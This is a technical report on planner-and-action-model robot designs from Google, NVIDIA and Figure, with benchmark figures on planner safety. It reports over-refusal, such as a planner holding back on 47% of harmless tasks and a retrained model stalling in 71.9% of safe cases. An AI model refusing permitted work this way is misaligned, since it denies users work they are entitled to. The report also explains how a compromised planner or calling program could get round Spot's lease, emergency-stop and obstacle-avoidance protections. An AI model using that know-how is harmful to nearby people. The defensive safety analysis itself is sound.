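Google introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, together with ER 2. Hansen and Xu describe it as a test of whether a model can safely direct an action model. The model has to enforce safety rules, monitor the surroundings, judge whether a task is physically possible, and ask a person when it is unsure. Parada adds that the benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls. This is a better test than written questions about injuries because it covers what the planner does with its tools. Both announcements refer to a separate safety technical report on Gemini Robotics 2 for details, and neither gives the number of test cases or a score.

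Google reports that ER 2 also stops a humanoid when a person comes near and has it resume work once the area is clear. ER 2 does this by calling a stop function, so the stop depends on the cloud planner and the connection to it. This is consistent with Google's earlier warning that the feature is not safety-rated. In the ER 2 model card, Google tells users not to use the model for any safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport.

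### Outside tests of planners' judgement

Google wrote the ASIMOV benchmarks and reports its own models' results on them. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) independently tests the same skill in other planners. Its 1,632 tasks are set in homes, workplaces, factories and public places. The model sees one image in 1,092 of them and a sequence of frames from a task already under way in the other 540. It must choose one of up to six responses: proceed, refuse, ask a question, proceed under stated constraints, recover from a failure without help, or call a person.

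Besides choosing the right response, the model must identify the source of the danger and propose a workable next action, with suitable constraints or a useful question where the response calls for one. Cui and colleagues count a decision as complete only if it passes every check that applies. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the tested model most similar to ER 2, scored 51.5% and 52.8%. When three more experts answered a sample of the tasks without seeing the reference answers, their majority choice of response matched the reference more than 90% of the time, so disagreement over the right response probably explains only a small part of the models' errors.

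The models seldom agreed to harmful requests. Gemini 3.8 Flash never did so on single images and did so 2.5% of the time on sequences. But it held back on 47% of the harmless single-image tasks. On sequences, it chose the wrong response in 63.6% of cases where the robot should have recovered on its own and in 46.3% of cases where the robot should have continued under constraints. A planner like this would seldom help with an openly malicious request, but it could easily stop a robot for no reason or fail to keep a kettle away from a power strip.

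The benchmark is limited as evidence about ER 2. Cui and colleagues did not test ER 2, which has extra training in physical reasoning, and they used images from a video generator and no robot. Another model marked the answers, though it agreed with human markers on at least 93% of a sample. The marking was fairly generous, since a model passed if it named at least half of the necessary constraints.

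Models can behave differently on real robots than they do with images or in simulation. In *LEASH*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks near people in simulation. On a physical arm, neither they nor Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon ever safely moved a cleaver around a hand or handed a small knife to a person. Many attempts failed because the robot never began the required movement. Those failures were safe, but they don't show that the models can do such work safely.

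### If the planner itself is faulty

Suppose the planner misidentifies bleach as milk and instructs the action model to fill a child's cup. The instruction "pour the white bottle into the cup" is readable and looks harmless. The planner will not refuse it, because its judgement of the instruction relies on the same misidentification. The action model detects a bottle and a cup and pours, staying well within any force limit. A person reading the instruction would also have to look at the bottle to catch the error.

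The case for DeepMind's layers is strongest when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the planner misses one dangerous situation in 20, and the controllers beneath it miss one in 10. If the misses are independent, one in 200 gets past both. Unlike a language model, the controllers don't read instructions, so no wording can make them push harder. Leaving semantic safety to the planner is reasonable when no other part can account for something like a nut allergy. Without that judgement, a robot would follow careless users' dangerous requests, which are probably more common than attacks on the planner.

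The argument is weaker if an adversary controls the planner. The planner's miss rate then rises to 100%, and one danger in 10 gets through. Dangers that the controllers cannot detect, such as the bleach, all get through. The robot also loses the stop that ER 2 triggers when a person approaches, because the planner has to call it. A stop that runs from its own sensor, with no link to the planner, would still work. This is the main reason for a robot maker to treat DeepMind's hardware layer as a requirement and the planner's caution as an addition.

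A separate model on the robot could add another safeguard by comparing each sentence the planner sends to the action model with the user's original request and the camera image, then blocking any that looked wrong. Google describes no such check. To keep working without a network, it would have to run on a small model, and EmbodiSafety's results for small models are discouraging. Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, agreed to 18% of harmful requests on single images. After Cui and colleagues trained it on 40,000 safety examples, it agreed to none. But on tasks already under way, the retrained model also held back in 71.9% of the cases where the robot could safely have continued.

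## Gemini Robotics ER 2 with Boston Dynamics' Spot: a cloud planner above a conventional controller

In Google's demonstration with Boston Dynamics' Spot, the software beneath the planner accepts only a fixed set of commands, whereas an action model will try to carry out almost any sentence a planner sends it.

Google released the demonstration alongside ER 2. A person asks for a snack in ordinary language, and Spot fetches some popcorn. ER 2 interprets the request and chooses each step, while Boston Dynamics' software on the robot handles walking, balance and grip. Boston Dynamics documents this software for developers, so outsiders can learn much more about which commands it rejects than they can for Google's action models.

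### The functions the planner can call

ER 2 communicates with Spot only through a program that the developer runs. ER 2 sends this program a tool call, and the program sends Spot a command. According to Agentpedia's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 developer guide*, Google's sample code works the same way, with a server that passes each call to an adapter for the particular robot.

For the popcorn demonstration, Hansen and Xu name only two groups of functions, for navigation and for moving the arm. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* gives more detail about an earlier demonstration, in which ER 1.5 used Spot to tidy a living room. Two Google developer guides, *Robotics with streaming* and *Task orchestration*, add example functions with their arguments. The functions in the popcorn demonstration may differ from these.

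| Function | Arguments | Effect | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GoTo` | A location | Spot walks there | Living-room demonstration |
| `TakePicture` | A camera | Returns an image | Living-room demonstration |
| `pickup` | An object found in an image | Spot grasps it | Living-room demonstration |
| `PutDown` | None described | Spot releases the object | Living-room demonstration |
| `navigate` | `name`, any text | Robot goes to a named waypoint | Google's streaming guide |
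| `send_message` | `target`, `message` | Speaks the message and delivers it to the user or another robot | Google's streaming guide |
| `move` | `x`, `y`, `high` | Arm moves to a position, raised or at table level | Google's simulated arm |
| `setGripperState` | `opened` | Gripper opens or closes | Google's simulated arm |

Boston Dynamics' engineers deliberately kept the list of functions the planner can call short. They also had to describe each function at length, for example explaining that Spot's front cameras sit too low to show the top of a raised surface. These descriptions influence the planner's requests, but only the list restricts them.

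Google's examples contain few checks between the model and the robot. In the streaming guide, the calling program passes every function name and argument to a placeholder, which prints the call and reports success. The developer has to replace the placeholder with real robot commands and add any rule about forbidden places. In the simulated arm example, a call to an unknown function does nothing, but the program still reports success to the model, as it does after every call. The program stops after 15 rounds to prevent endless loops, but one round can contain several movements, and the program doesn't check whether `x` and `y` are on the table.

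These are teaching examples, and Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* makes developers responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe. A developer who connected them to a real robot without adding checks would rely entirely on the robot's own protections.

The living-room demonstration had at least one check. If the planner called for Spot to pick something up while its gripper was full, the function returned a message that it could not. This catches a mistake in the sequence of actions, but it doesn't test whether the object is safe to pick up.

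### One camera frame a second

Google's streaming interface accepts at most one video frame a second. A frame alone doesn't make the model respond, so the program has to send text or audio with it. Google recommends a "heartbeat", in which the program sends the latest frame about once a second with a short text prompt to call `ack` if the current step is going well, or `run_instruction` with the next step if the current one is complete.

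A person who steps in front of the robot just after one frame does not appear to the planner until the next frame, a second later. By then a robot walking at 1 m/s has moved a metre, and the model has not yet started its reply. Spot therefore needs its own way to avoid people.

The way the program calls movement functions could delay a stop further. Google tells developers to mark physical actions as "blocking", so that the model waits for the robot to finish before choosing the next step. Read strictly, this would prevent the planner from calling a stop function while Spot is walking. Google also recommends keeping the heartbeat running during movement, but the example program handles calls one at a time. If a developer replaced its placeholder with a command that waits until Spot arrives, the heartbeat would pause. Running the command in a separate thread would avoid this.

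### Who may command Spot

A program that wants to move Spot needs a lease, which gives it control of the whole robot or of only the legs, arm or gripper. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* sets out how this works:

1. The program requests the lease and receives it if no other program holds it.
2. It keeps sending signals to retain the lease. If they stop for long enough, the lease becomes "stale" and another program can acquire it.
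3. It attaches the lease to each command. Spot checks that the lease is valid, covers the right part of the robot and is the newest one issued, and rejects the command otherwise.

The lease prevents two programs from accidentally giving Spot conflicting orders, but it doesn't check the orders themselves. If a faulty or compromised planner sends a bad call, the calling program attaches its valid lease and Spot accepts the command.

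A program can also take the lease from its current owner by force, although Boston Dynamics reserves this function for people who know what they are taking control from. The example program in a university tutorial, UW Robot Learning's *Sending Commands to Boston Dynamics Spot* (2021), takes the lease this way. DroneDeploy's software, which can command Spot, does the same if another program holds the lease. After a program takes the lease from Spot's tablet controller, Spot rejects the tablet's commands until the person using it takes control back.

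### The emergency-stop check-in

Spot also has a software emergency stop, which lets the motors run only while certain programs keep reporting in. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes the steps:

1. A program sends Spot a configuration. This states how many "endpoints" (programs that must report in) to expect and how long each may stay silent.
2. Each endpoint registers with Spot.
3. Spot sends each endpoint a number, and the endpoint returns it with every binary digit flipped. A wrong answer does not reset the timer.
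4. Spot allows motor power while every endpoint is reporting on time and none is requesting a stop.

An endpoint can request a power cut either immediately or after Spot tries to stop and sit down. If an endpoint fails to check in, Spot turns off its motors, according to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*.

The calling program controls much of this protection. It can set the configuration, including a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds (more than 18 hours) for the main endpoint. Setting a new configuration during a walk has the same effect as requesting an immediate power cut, but the program can then register under the new rules and restore power. Since version 3.3 of Spot's software, a program can also operate the robot without using this service. Boston Dynamics' newer *Keepalive Service* automatically adds a timeout when a program registers an endpoint or acquires a lease, but programs can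 remove those timeouts.

Even a short timeout would protect against only some failures. Commands reach Spot over two links, one from Google's servers to the calling program and one from that program to Spot, and the check-in tests only the second. If the first link failed, the calling program could keep checking in while Spot walked to the last waypoint it had received. The check-ins would also continue if the planner sent a harmful call. In the university tutorial, the same program sends the check-ins and commands the robot, so the check-in detects little more than a crash or a lost connection.

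A second endpoint on a handheld device would help more. Spot needs every endpoint to report to keep its motors powered, so the person holding the device could cut the power whatever the planner requested. Spot also has a physical button at the rear that cuts motor power, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*. The button doesn't depend on the calling program, but someone has to reach the robot to press it.

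### Obstacle avoidance and speed

Spot uses its cameras to avoid obstacles as it walks. In the version 3 releases of Boston Dynamics' development kit, a program can attach optional settings to a walking command. One sets a maximum speed, and others switch off parts of obstacle avoidance. A developer may switch these off, for example, to let Spot get close enough to a table to reach something on it.

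Boston Dynamics' *Protocol Documentation* also includes a trial command that lets the caller set the arm's stiffness and damping, which affect how the arm responds when it touches something.

### The difference between a limit and a setting

A limit on the caller holds regardless of what the caller sends. Settings can also reduce accidents, but the caller can change them, so they give no protection if an adversary controls the caller.

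The difference shows up in the reachable behaviour. Write F_s for the filter F with settings s. If the builder fixes s, the filter narrows what a caller can make the robot do. But a caller that can choose s from a set of settings S can produce all the movements in

{ F_s(π(o, m)) : m ∈ M, s ∈ S }.

If S includes "off", this set contains every movement that the robot could make without the filter.

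| Protection | What it tests | Calling program's control over it |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | Whether the command comes from the current owner | Needs a lease, but can take one by force |
| Emergency-stop check-in | Whether the endpoints are responding | Sets the endpoints and timeouts, and can run Spot without the service |
| Button on the robot | Whether a person has pressed it | None |
| Obstacle avoidance | Whether something is in the way | Can switch off parts of it |
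| Speed cap | How fast Spot walks | Chooses the maximum for a command |

In the demonstration, the planner calls a program and the program calls Spot, so a protection that limits the planner can be a setting for the program. If a developer writes a cap of 0.5 m/s into the code behind `navigate`, the planner can't exceed it, because `navigate` accepts only the name of a place. But anyone who controls the program can raise the cap.

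None of the listed functions lets the planner change the lease, the check-in, the speed or the obstacle avoidance. A developer could weaken this protection by adding a `speed` argument, or by giving the planner a general function that sends any command to Spot. Running model-written code with access to Spot's development kit would be riskier still. Google supports code execution on the standard version of ER 2 but not on the streaming version. The computer that runs the calling program also needs protection, because an attacker who takes it over gets all of the program's control over Spot.

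### What a wrong plan could still do

If someone has moved a sofa across the usual route to the kitchen and the planner still sends Spot that way, Spot should go around the sofa or stop in front of it, provided obstacle avoidance is on. The planner's mistake wastes some time, but Spot doesn't need to understand the errand to avoid a collision.

When Spot tidies shoes, its controller would not stop the planner from leaving one in a dangerous place, because the controller handles walking and grasping and has no rule about where shoes belong. The planner might send Spot to the front door, have it pick up a shoe, and have it put the shoe down at the top of the stairs, where someone could later trip over it and fall. Each call is on the list, and Spot can do all of this slowly without bumping into anything.

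The short list does make this kind of error easier to prevent. The calling program could reject any command to put an object down at the top of the stairs, or leave that place off the list of destinations. With ten named places, there are only 90 ways to carry an object from one to another, so a tester can review them all.

Grasping is harder to check. In *Grasping*, an example program from Boston Dynamics, a person clicks on an item in a camera image and Spot picks it up. A planner can choose the point instead, since ER models mark objects with coordinates from 0 to 1,000 in each direction. Each image has about a million possible points, and the object at a given point can change when someone moves things. A tester could approve every destination without knowing what Spot would be carrying.

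The `send_message` function doesn't move the robot that calls it, but it can deliver instructions to another robot, such as the two-armed Franka in Google's demonstration with several robots. If that robot uses an action model that follows free-form instructions, a faulty planner on Spot might cause movements that are not on Spot's own list. A developer would need to check these messages as carefully as commands to walk or grasp.

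## NVIDIA's GR00T: two systems that run wherever the builder puts them

NVIDIA, which makes the computers inside many robots, publishes the weights (trained parameters) of its GR00T N1 action models. Builders can run the same model on the robot, on a server in the next room or in the cloud, whereas Google decides where its Gemini Robotics models run. NVIDIA describes GR00T N1 as having a slow System 2 and a fast System 1, but its standard server software runs both on one machine and sends the robot finished movements.

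### GR00T N1

NVIDIA released the first version of GR00T, an action model for humanoid robots, in March 2025. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a network of 2.2 billion parameters. System 2, a VLM called Eagle-2, has 1.34 billion of them. System 1, a diffusion transformer that turns random numbers into movements over several passes, has most of the rest. The VLM ran at 10 Hz on an L40, a data-centre chip, and NVIDIA reports a rate of 120 Hz for the movements.

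The 120 Hz figure probably counts individual actions, not new predictions. The model predicts actions in chunks of 16, and each chunk takes 63.9 ms on the L40, so it can make at most about 15 predictions a second. At 120 actions a second, the robot would use 12 actions for each run of the VLM. But the team recorded its humanoid demonstrations at 20 Hz, and at that speed a robot would take 0.8 seconds to finish a chunk.

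A prediction goes through these steps:

1. The VLM turns each camera image into 64 tokens (lists of numbers that each describe part of the image) and processes them together with the words of the instruction.
2. The diffusion transformer receives the VLM's features, which are the numbers the VLM has computed for each token by its 12th layer. The team found that a middle layer gave faster predictions and more successes than the last one.
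3. A small network specific to the robot's body converts its joint readings into a form that the transformer can use.
4. The transformer refines 16 random actions in four passes.
5. Another body-specific network converts the result into commands for that robot.

The planner message in this design is therefore a set of latent vectors, one per token.

### Flow matching and cross-attention

The team trained the transformer by flow matching, which teaches a network to turn noise into data in small steps. Let A be a chunk of actions from a demonstration and ε a chunk of random numbers of the same size. Training picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

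A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε.

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstration. The network receives the mixture, the joint readings and the VLM's features, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. (The formula in *GR00T N1* has the opposite sign, which does not fit the update rule that follows it.)

To produce a movement, the model starts from noise and adds a quarter of the predicted direction four times. Suppose the right target for one joint is 0.1 radians and the noise starts at 0.9. A perfect network would predict −0.8 each time, and the value would go to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A real network has to estimate the direction again at each step. Different noise can lead to different movements in the same scene, such as gripping a mug by the handle or by the rim, so a tester has to run each case more than once.

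The transformer alternates between self-attention and cross-attention layers. In self-attention layers, the 16 actions and the joint readings exchange information, which helps coordinate the movements. In cross-attention layers, each action takes a weighted average of the VLM's features, using weights the network computes. For example, an action that closes the hand might draw mainly on the features of the image patch that contains the mug.

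System 1 in this design has no camera input. If someone moves the mug, it can't detect the change until the VLM has processed a new image. In the notation a = π(o, m), the observation o contains only joint readings, and all information about the room arrives in the message m. A bad message can therefore give System 1 wrong information about the room as well as the goal.

The team kept the VLM's language component frozen and used errors in the movements to train the rest, including the VLM's image encoder. NVIDIA describes this training as joint and end-to-end. Nobody specified what the individual numbers in the features should mean, and a builder who replaced the VLM would have to retrain the transformer to work with the new one's features.

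The training data came from robots, simulation and video. Human operators recorded 88 hours on the humanoid, and video generators expanded this to 827 hours. A simulator produced another 780,000 demonstrations, equivalent to 6,500 hours. Videos of people contain no joint commands, so a separate network inferred approximate actions from pairs of frames.

### How N1 performed

The team compared N1 with two established methods that have no large VLM. The table gives success rates for N1 and Diffusion Policy, the stronger of the two methods, from NVIDIA's launch post.

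| Test | Tasks | Diffusion Policy | GR00T N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated kitchen, one arm | 24 | 25.6% | 32.1% |
| Simulated two-armed tasks | 9 | 56.1% | 66.5% |
| Simulated GR-1 humanoid at a table | 24 | 32.7% | 50.0% |
| Real GR-1, a tenth of the data | 13 | 10.2% | 42.6% |
| Real GR-1, all the data | 13 | 46.4% | 76.8% |

In simulation, each model learned from 100 demonstrations per task and made 100 attempts. The team reported the best of the last five saved versions, which inflates every model's score. On the real robot, operators collected between 15 minutes and 3 hours of demonstrations per task. Each model then made 10 attempts at each task, except for a packing task, which it attempted 5 times. Partly finished work earned partial credit.

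The gain on the real robot is too large to be chance. N1 trained on a tenth of the data performed nearly as well as Diffusion Policy trained on all of it. But N1 also had far more pre-training than the models it was compared with, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of dividing the model in two. All of these tests scored whether the robot completed its task, and none gave the transformer wrong features.

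### Later versions

N1.6 added whole-body control and a VLM from NVIDIA's Cosmos Reason series, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches physical AI models for next-generation robots*. NVIDIA also made relative actions the default for most robots in this version because they produced smoother and more accurate motion. A relative action describes a change, such as "2 cm to the left", rather than a position. A program that keeps the hand out of a forbidden area therefore has to add up the changes from the hand's current position before it can check a chunk of actions.

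NVIDIA (2026) released N1.7 in April 2026, with 3 billion parameters, a newer VLM and a 32-layer transformer. NVIDIA's *GR00T H N1.7*, the model card for a variant, describes the same flow matching and cross-attention as in N1. The main change was the training data, which now included 20,854 hours of first-person video recorded by people. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that in the research behind this change, average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. That research used a robot hand that closely resembled a human one, and the survey leaves open whether the method works as well for other hands.

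GR00T can also work above a separate whole-body controller. According to OpenAgent's summary of NVIDIA's software, GR00T predicts latent tokens, which a learned controller called GEAR-SONIC decodes into coordinated movements of the legs, arms and hands. *HuGe* (2026), a paper by other researchers, also trains action models to predict SONIC's motion tokens, in one-second chunks of 50 steps at 50 Hz. A robot that receives these tokens has its own learned controller beneath the action model, but the tokens are again a code that people cannot read.

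NVIDIA announced GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, calls it a world action model, meaning that it predicts both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. It takes recent camera frames, an instruction and the robot's state, and produces future images and the matching movements, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026). Small modules specific to each robot body then convert the shared plan into motor commands.

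Across 50 tasks, GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts without any demonstrations on the target robot, 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. The last figure is less impressive than it looks because NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already exceeded 80% success after five demonstrations, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). The same article reports that the researchers acknowledge that the model has no sense of touch and sometimes overlooks small errors, such as a half-turned screw.

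The slow planner is now a separate language model above GR00T 2. It divides a job into steps and tracks progress, much as Gemini Robotics-ER does. The robots assembled a toy plane, tractor and car in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts each with this planner, compared with 71 to 84 without it. The planner can also mark a grasping point and a destination on the camera image, which raised success on short tasks from 40% to 92% with one type of arm. A person could check those marks before the robot moved. But planning takes time, and in a waste-sorting test the robot waited an average of more than seven seconds between decisions.

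### Choosing the machine

NVIDIA supported the first GR00T N1 on both the A6000, a workstation graphics card, and the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for use inside robots. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* gives instructions for running N1.7 on the Orin's successor. Turbo, the smaller version of GR00T 2, also runs inside a humanoid, taking 124 ms per prediction on a Jetson Thor.

NVIDIA itself chose onboard computing for the humanoid design it announced for researchers in June 2026. The robot weighs 150 pounds (68 kg), can lift up to 15 kg, and runs both the model and the control software on its Jetson Thor, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia Isaac GR00T is a reference for academic research* (2026). Its remote control has an emergency stop, which works only if a person is watching and presses it.

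Running the model on another machine takes little extra code. For N1.7, a developer starts a policy server and connects a small client program to it. The example client connects to `localhost`, the same computer, but a developer can replace this with another machine's address. In NVIDIA's *Isaac GR00T* software repository, the first step of the N1.6 instructions is labeled "On GPU server".

At each request, the client sends the server camera images, the instruction and the joint readings, and the server returns actions. In the original inference code in NVIDIA's *Isaac GR00T*, both systems run in the same place because a single function, `get_action`, takes this observation and returns an action chunk. The VLM's features stay on the server, and the robot receives the actions.

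Each request to this interface passes through both halves of the released model, which also suggests that they don't run at separate speeds. Jiang and colleagues, several of them at NVIDIA, wrote in February 2026 that they knew of no widely adopted open implementation that runs the two halves of a diffusion-style action model at separate speeds. GR00T's "System 1" and "System 2" are better read as names for two parts of one network than as separate programs running at different speeds.

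### What VLA-Perf estimates for each location

Jiang and colleagues used a tool called VLA-Perf to estimate the model speeds quoted earlier. Their main test case was π0, which has 2.7 billion parameters and is close to N1.7 in size. The delays below cover the time from the camera image to the arrival of the action chunk, with the whole model running in one place.

| Where the model runs | Connection | Delay | Predictions a second, if the robot waits for each |
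|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Jetson Thor) | None | 52.6 ms | 19.0 |
| Nearby server (B100) | WiFi 7 | 8.4 ms | 119.7 |
| Nearby server (B100) | 5G | 27.8 ms | 35.9 |
| Nearby server (B100) | 4G | 73.0 ms | 13.7 |
| Cloud, fast link (B100) | Wired | 23.4 ms | 42.8 |
| Cloud, slow link (B100) | 4G | 273.4 ms | 3.7 |

Although these estimates are upper bounds, they show why a builder might give up onboard control. A data-centre chip computes so much faster than Thor that it is faster overall even when reached over WiFi, 5G or a fast cloud link, and slower only when the connection is poor.

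Running the two parts at different speeds on the robot helps less than the dual-system idea suggests. On Thor, π0's small action network takes 26.2 ms, longer than the 20.3 ms for its much larger language model, because it runs ten times for each chunk of actions. Limiting the language model to 5 runs a second raised the estimated rate from 19.0 to only 27.8 predictions a second.

In the split between server and robot that Jiang and colleagues found slow, π0 has to send the robot intermediate results from every layer of its VLM. Their reported download times imply about 15 MB per prediction, whereas a finished chunk of 700 numbers takes 1.4 kB at two bytes each.

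The download would be much shorter for a model like N1, whose diffusion transformer reads the output of one layer. *GR00T N1* does not state how long each token's vector is. If each vector has 2,000 numbers, and one image and a short instruction take up 85 tokens, the message would be about 340 kB and would take about 15 ms over the same 5G link. A builder could therefore run GR00T's diffusion transformer on the robot without a long download, but would have to modify the server that NVIDIA supplies.

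### One server for 64 robots

A factory that moves its models off the robots can share one server among many robots. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) describes Robion, a system that does this over a low-latency wireless network. As with NVIDIA's server, robots send requests and get action chunks back. Robion runs the VLM stage for some requests at the same time as the action stage for others on one chip. The VLM needs mostly computation and the action network mostly memory, so the two stages strain different parts of the hardware.

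Running eight models on a server with four graphics chips, Robion handled up to 64 robots while meeting the deadline for 98% of requests. With single models, it served 1.5 times as many robots on average as a system that ran each request straight through. Running the model on a server can also extend a robot's battery life. In earlier work cited by Adamopoulos and colleagues, running the model on the robot shortened its operating time by up to 45%.

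A robot that asks for a new chunk of actions twice a second, the rate Adamopoulos and colleagues give for π0, makes 7,200 requests an hour. If 2% of them miss the deadline, about 144 answers an hour arrive late. Many of these would do no harm, because the robot may still have actions left from the previous chunk.

A crash or a compromise of the shared server could also affect all 64 robots at once. Adamopoulos and colleagues designed Robion to meet deadlines, and checking whether a chunk arrives on time doesn't show whether it is harmful.

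### What the robot can refuse

The builder's choice of location determines what a check on the robot has to work with.

| Arrangement | What reaches the robot | What a simple rule on the robot can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems on a server | Action chunk | The chunk itself |
| VLM on a server, diffusion transformer on the robot | Latent vectors | Only the chunk that the transformer produces from them |
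| Both systems on the robot | An instruction | The sentence, then the chunk |
| Action model on a server, SONIC on the robot | Motion tokens | Only the joint commands that SONIC produces from them |

Finished movements are numbers about the robot's own body, so a short program can check whether they are too fast. If successive targets for a joint are 0.3 radians apart and the robot runs at 20 Hz, the joint would have to turn 6 radians, almost a full rotation, every second. The program can reject that chunk before the arm moves, but it can't detect whether the hand is holding a cup of water or a pan of hot oil. If the builder adds no such program, the robot will attempt whatever the server sends.

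When the diffusion transformer runs on the robot, it turns messages into actions without checking them. Like the first Gemini Robotics decoder, it learned from demonstrations, which may make erratic movements less likely when a random fault corrupts the features. It offers much less protection against wrong instructions, because flow matching always produces 16 actions and the model has no output for refusing. The transformer also has no view of the room, so it has no evidence against a message that mistakenly locates a cup where someone's hand is.

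The same speed and position rules work in either arrangement, because they apply to the action chunk after the model has produced it. Those rules give the builder a firm limit, while the onboard transformer at best reduces how often they are needed. Running both systems on the robot helps more, because there is then no remote VLM that could send bad features. An outside planner could still send harmful instructions, as with Gemini Robotics On-Device, but only as words or, with GR00T 2, marks on an image.

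### What open weights let outsiders test

NVIDIA has not published a measurement of how much the diffusion transformer narrows the robot's behaviour, but outsiders could measure it. The N1 release includes the model, training data and simulated tasks. In simulation, a researcher could pair the features from one scene with the joint readings from another and record how often the resulting movements leave the work area or exceed a safe speed. Comparing those rates with the rates for random joint commands would show how much protection the transformer adds. Outsiders cannot run this test on Google's decoder because Google has not released it.

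Access to the weights also lets a tester search for the worst features instead of sampling at random, which would give a much better estimate of the reachable set. An adversary can run the same search in private, without access to the robot.

The results would apply only to the published model. NVIDIA expects builders to train GR00T further on their own robots, and that training can change how the transformer responds to a bad message. Foxconn, which is applying GR00T 2 to server manufacturing, would need to test its own version along with any limits it has placed beneath the model.

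## Figure's Helix: both systems on the robot

Figure, the American company whose humanoid robots Helix controls, says that both of Helix's models run on the robot, though people often cite Helix as an example of a large cloud model directing a small model on a robot. Figure's February 2025 announcement, *Helix*, presents the system as the first action model to run entirely on low-power graphics chips inside a robot.

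Figure's main video may have encouraged the misreading. It showed two robots putting away groceries together, and New Atlas called the system a "hive-mind". Gadget Review's *Figure Unveils Helix* used the same word and warned that details of people's homes could end up on central servers. According to Figure, each robot ran its own copy of the same network, and people coordinated the two with sentences such as "Hand the bag of cookies to the robot on your right".

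A robot that runs its own models can still have network connections. In May 2026 Figure streamed eight hours of its robots sorting packages. According to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026), all the models ran onboard without a cloud connection, but a network linked the robots so they could keep the conveyor running.

### One vector in shared memory

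Helix's planner is an open-weight VLM with 7 billion parameters that Figure trained further. The fast policy has 80 million, about 1/88 as many. Given an instruction such as "Pick up the ketchup", they work as follows:

1. The planner takes in the latest camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and the instruction.
2. It condenses everything relevant to the task into one latent vector and writes it to shared memory, which both programs can use. It does this 7 to 9 times a second.
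3. The fast policy reads the newest vector 200 times a second, along with fresh images and joint readings.
4. It converts the vector to the format of its own visual features and adds it to the list of them, so the planner's message becomes one more item for the policy to draw on.
5. It outputs targets for 35 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement) in the wrists, fingers, torso and head.

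Helix's fast policy has its own visual input, which the fast half of GR00T N1 lacks. Helix therefore meets the criterion for a dual system that *OpenHelix* uses to exclude GR00T N1.

Each robot has two embedded graphics chips, one for the planner and one for the fast policy. At two bytes per parameter, the planner would need about 14 GB of memory and the policy only 0.16 GB. With separate chips, the planner's computation doesn't delay the policy, which has to finish a step every 5 ms. Figure does not name the chips in the Helix announcement. Its Figure 02 robot uses NVIDIA chips and has three times the AI computing power of the previous model, according to Martin's *Figure Unveils Next-Gen Conversational Humanoid Robot With 3x AI Computing*.

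The fast policy also outputs an estimate of how much of the task is complete, which Figure uses to link one behaviour to the next. In Google's two-model system, the cloud planner estimates progress. Helix's estimate comes from a faster network with more recent images, but it measures progress on whatever task the vector encodes. If that is the wrong task, the policy can output 100% after completing it.

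### Training through the vector

Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of recordings of people remotely operating robots. Another VLM labeled each clip with an instruction that would have produced the movement in it.

Let o be the current observation, o′ the slightly older one that the planner used, and ℓ the instruction. The planner f writes the vector z = f(o′, ℓ), and the fast policy produces the movement π(o, z). Training reduces the error between this movement and the operator's movement a*, for example the squared difference

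L = |π(o, f(o′, ℓ)) − a*|².

The training software calculates the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. It carries this calculation back from the policy, through z, into the planner. Suppose the operator reached left for the ketchup and the policy reached right. The software uses the gradient to find which change in the vector would have brought the hand closer to the operator's, and adjusts the planner to produce a vector more like that. It adjusts the policy at the same time.

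As in NVIDIA's joint training of GR00T, the two networks learn their own code for communicating, which nobody designed. Figure lists the freedom to improve each system separately as an advantage of its design, but a new planner would still require further training of the fast policy. The fit between the two can be delicate. When the *OpenHelix* team joined a planner to an already trained fast policy, training both at once made the model collapse unless they first trained the small network connecting them.

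Running the planner onboard shortens its delay but doesn't remove it. If Helix's planner runs 8 times a second and starts each pass when the last one ends, the current vector comes from an image that is between 125 and 250 ms old.

Figure allowed for the planner's delay by adding a time offset in training. The planner received an older observation than the policy did, and Figure set the gap to match the difference in delay between the two models on the robot. This encourages the policy to take an object's position from its own recent image and the goal from the planner's vector. If both models had trained on images taken at the same instant, the policy could have learned to rely on the vector for positions too, and would then have reached for where the object used to be.

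Figure does not publish the size of the offset. A single offset suits a planner that runs on the robot, where the delay should vary little, but one that runs across a network would need training for variable delay.

### Helix 02 and System 0

In January 2026 Figure introduced Helix 02, which controls the whole body, including the legs. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three networks running at different speeds:

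| Part | Rate | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 (planner) | 7–9 Hz in the first Helix | Images and language | Latent vectors |
| System 1 (fast policy) | 200 Hz | The vectors, head and palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors, readings from the whole body | Targets for every joint |
| System 0 | 1,000 Hz | Joint readings and the motion of the robot's base | Commands to the motors |

System 0, the new layer, has 10 million parameters and makes five corrections for each set of targets from the fast policy. Figure built it to keep the robot balanced, manage contact with objects and the floor, and coordinate the limbs. For example, lifting a stack of plates shifts the robot's weight forward, and System 0 can adjust the legs before the fast policy produces its next set of targets.

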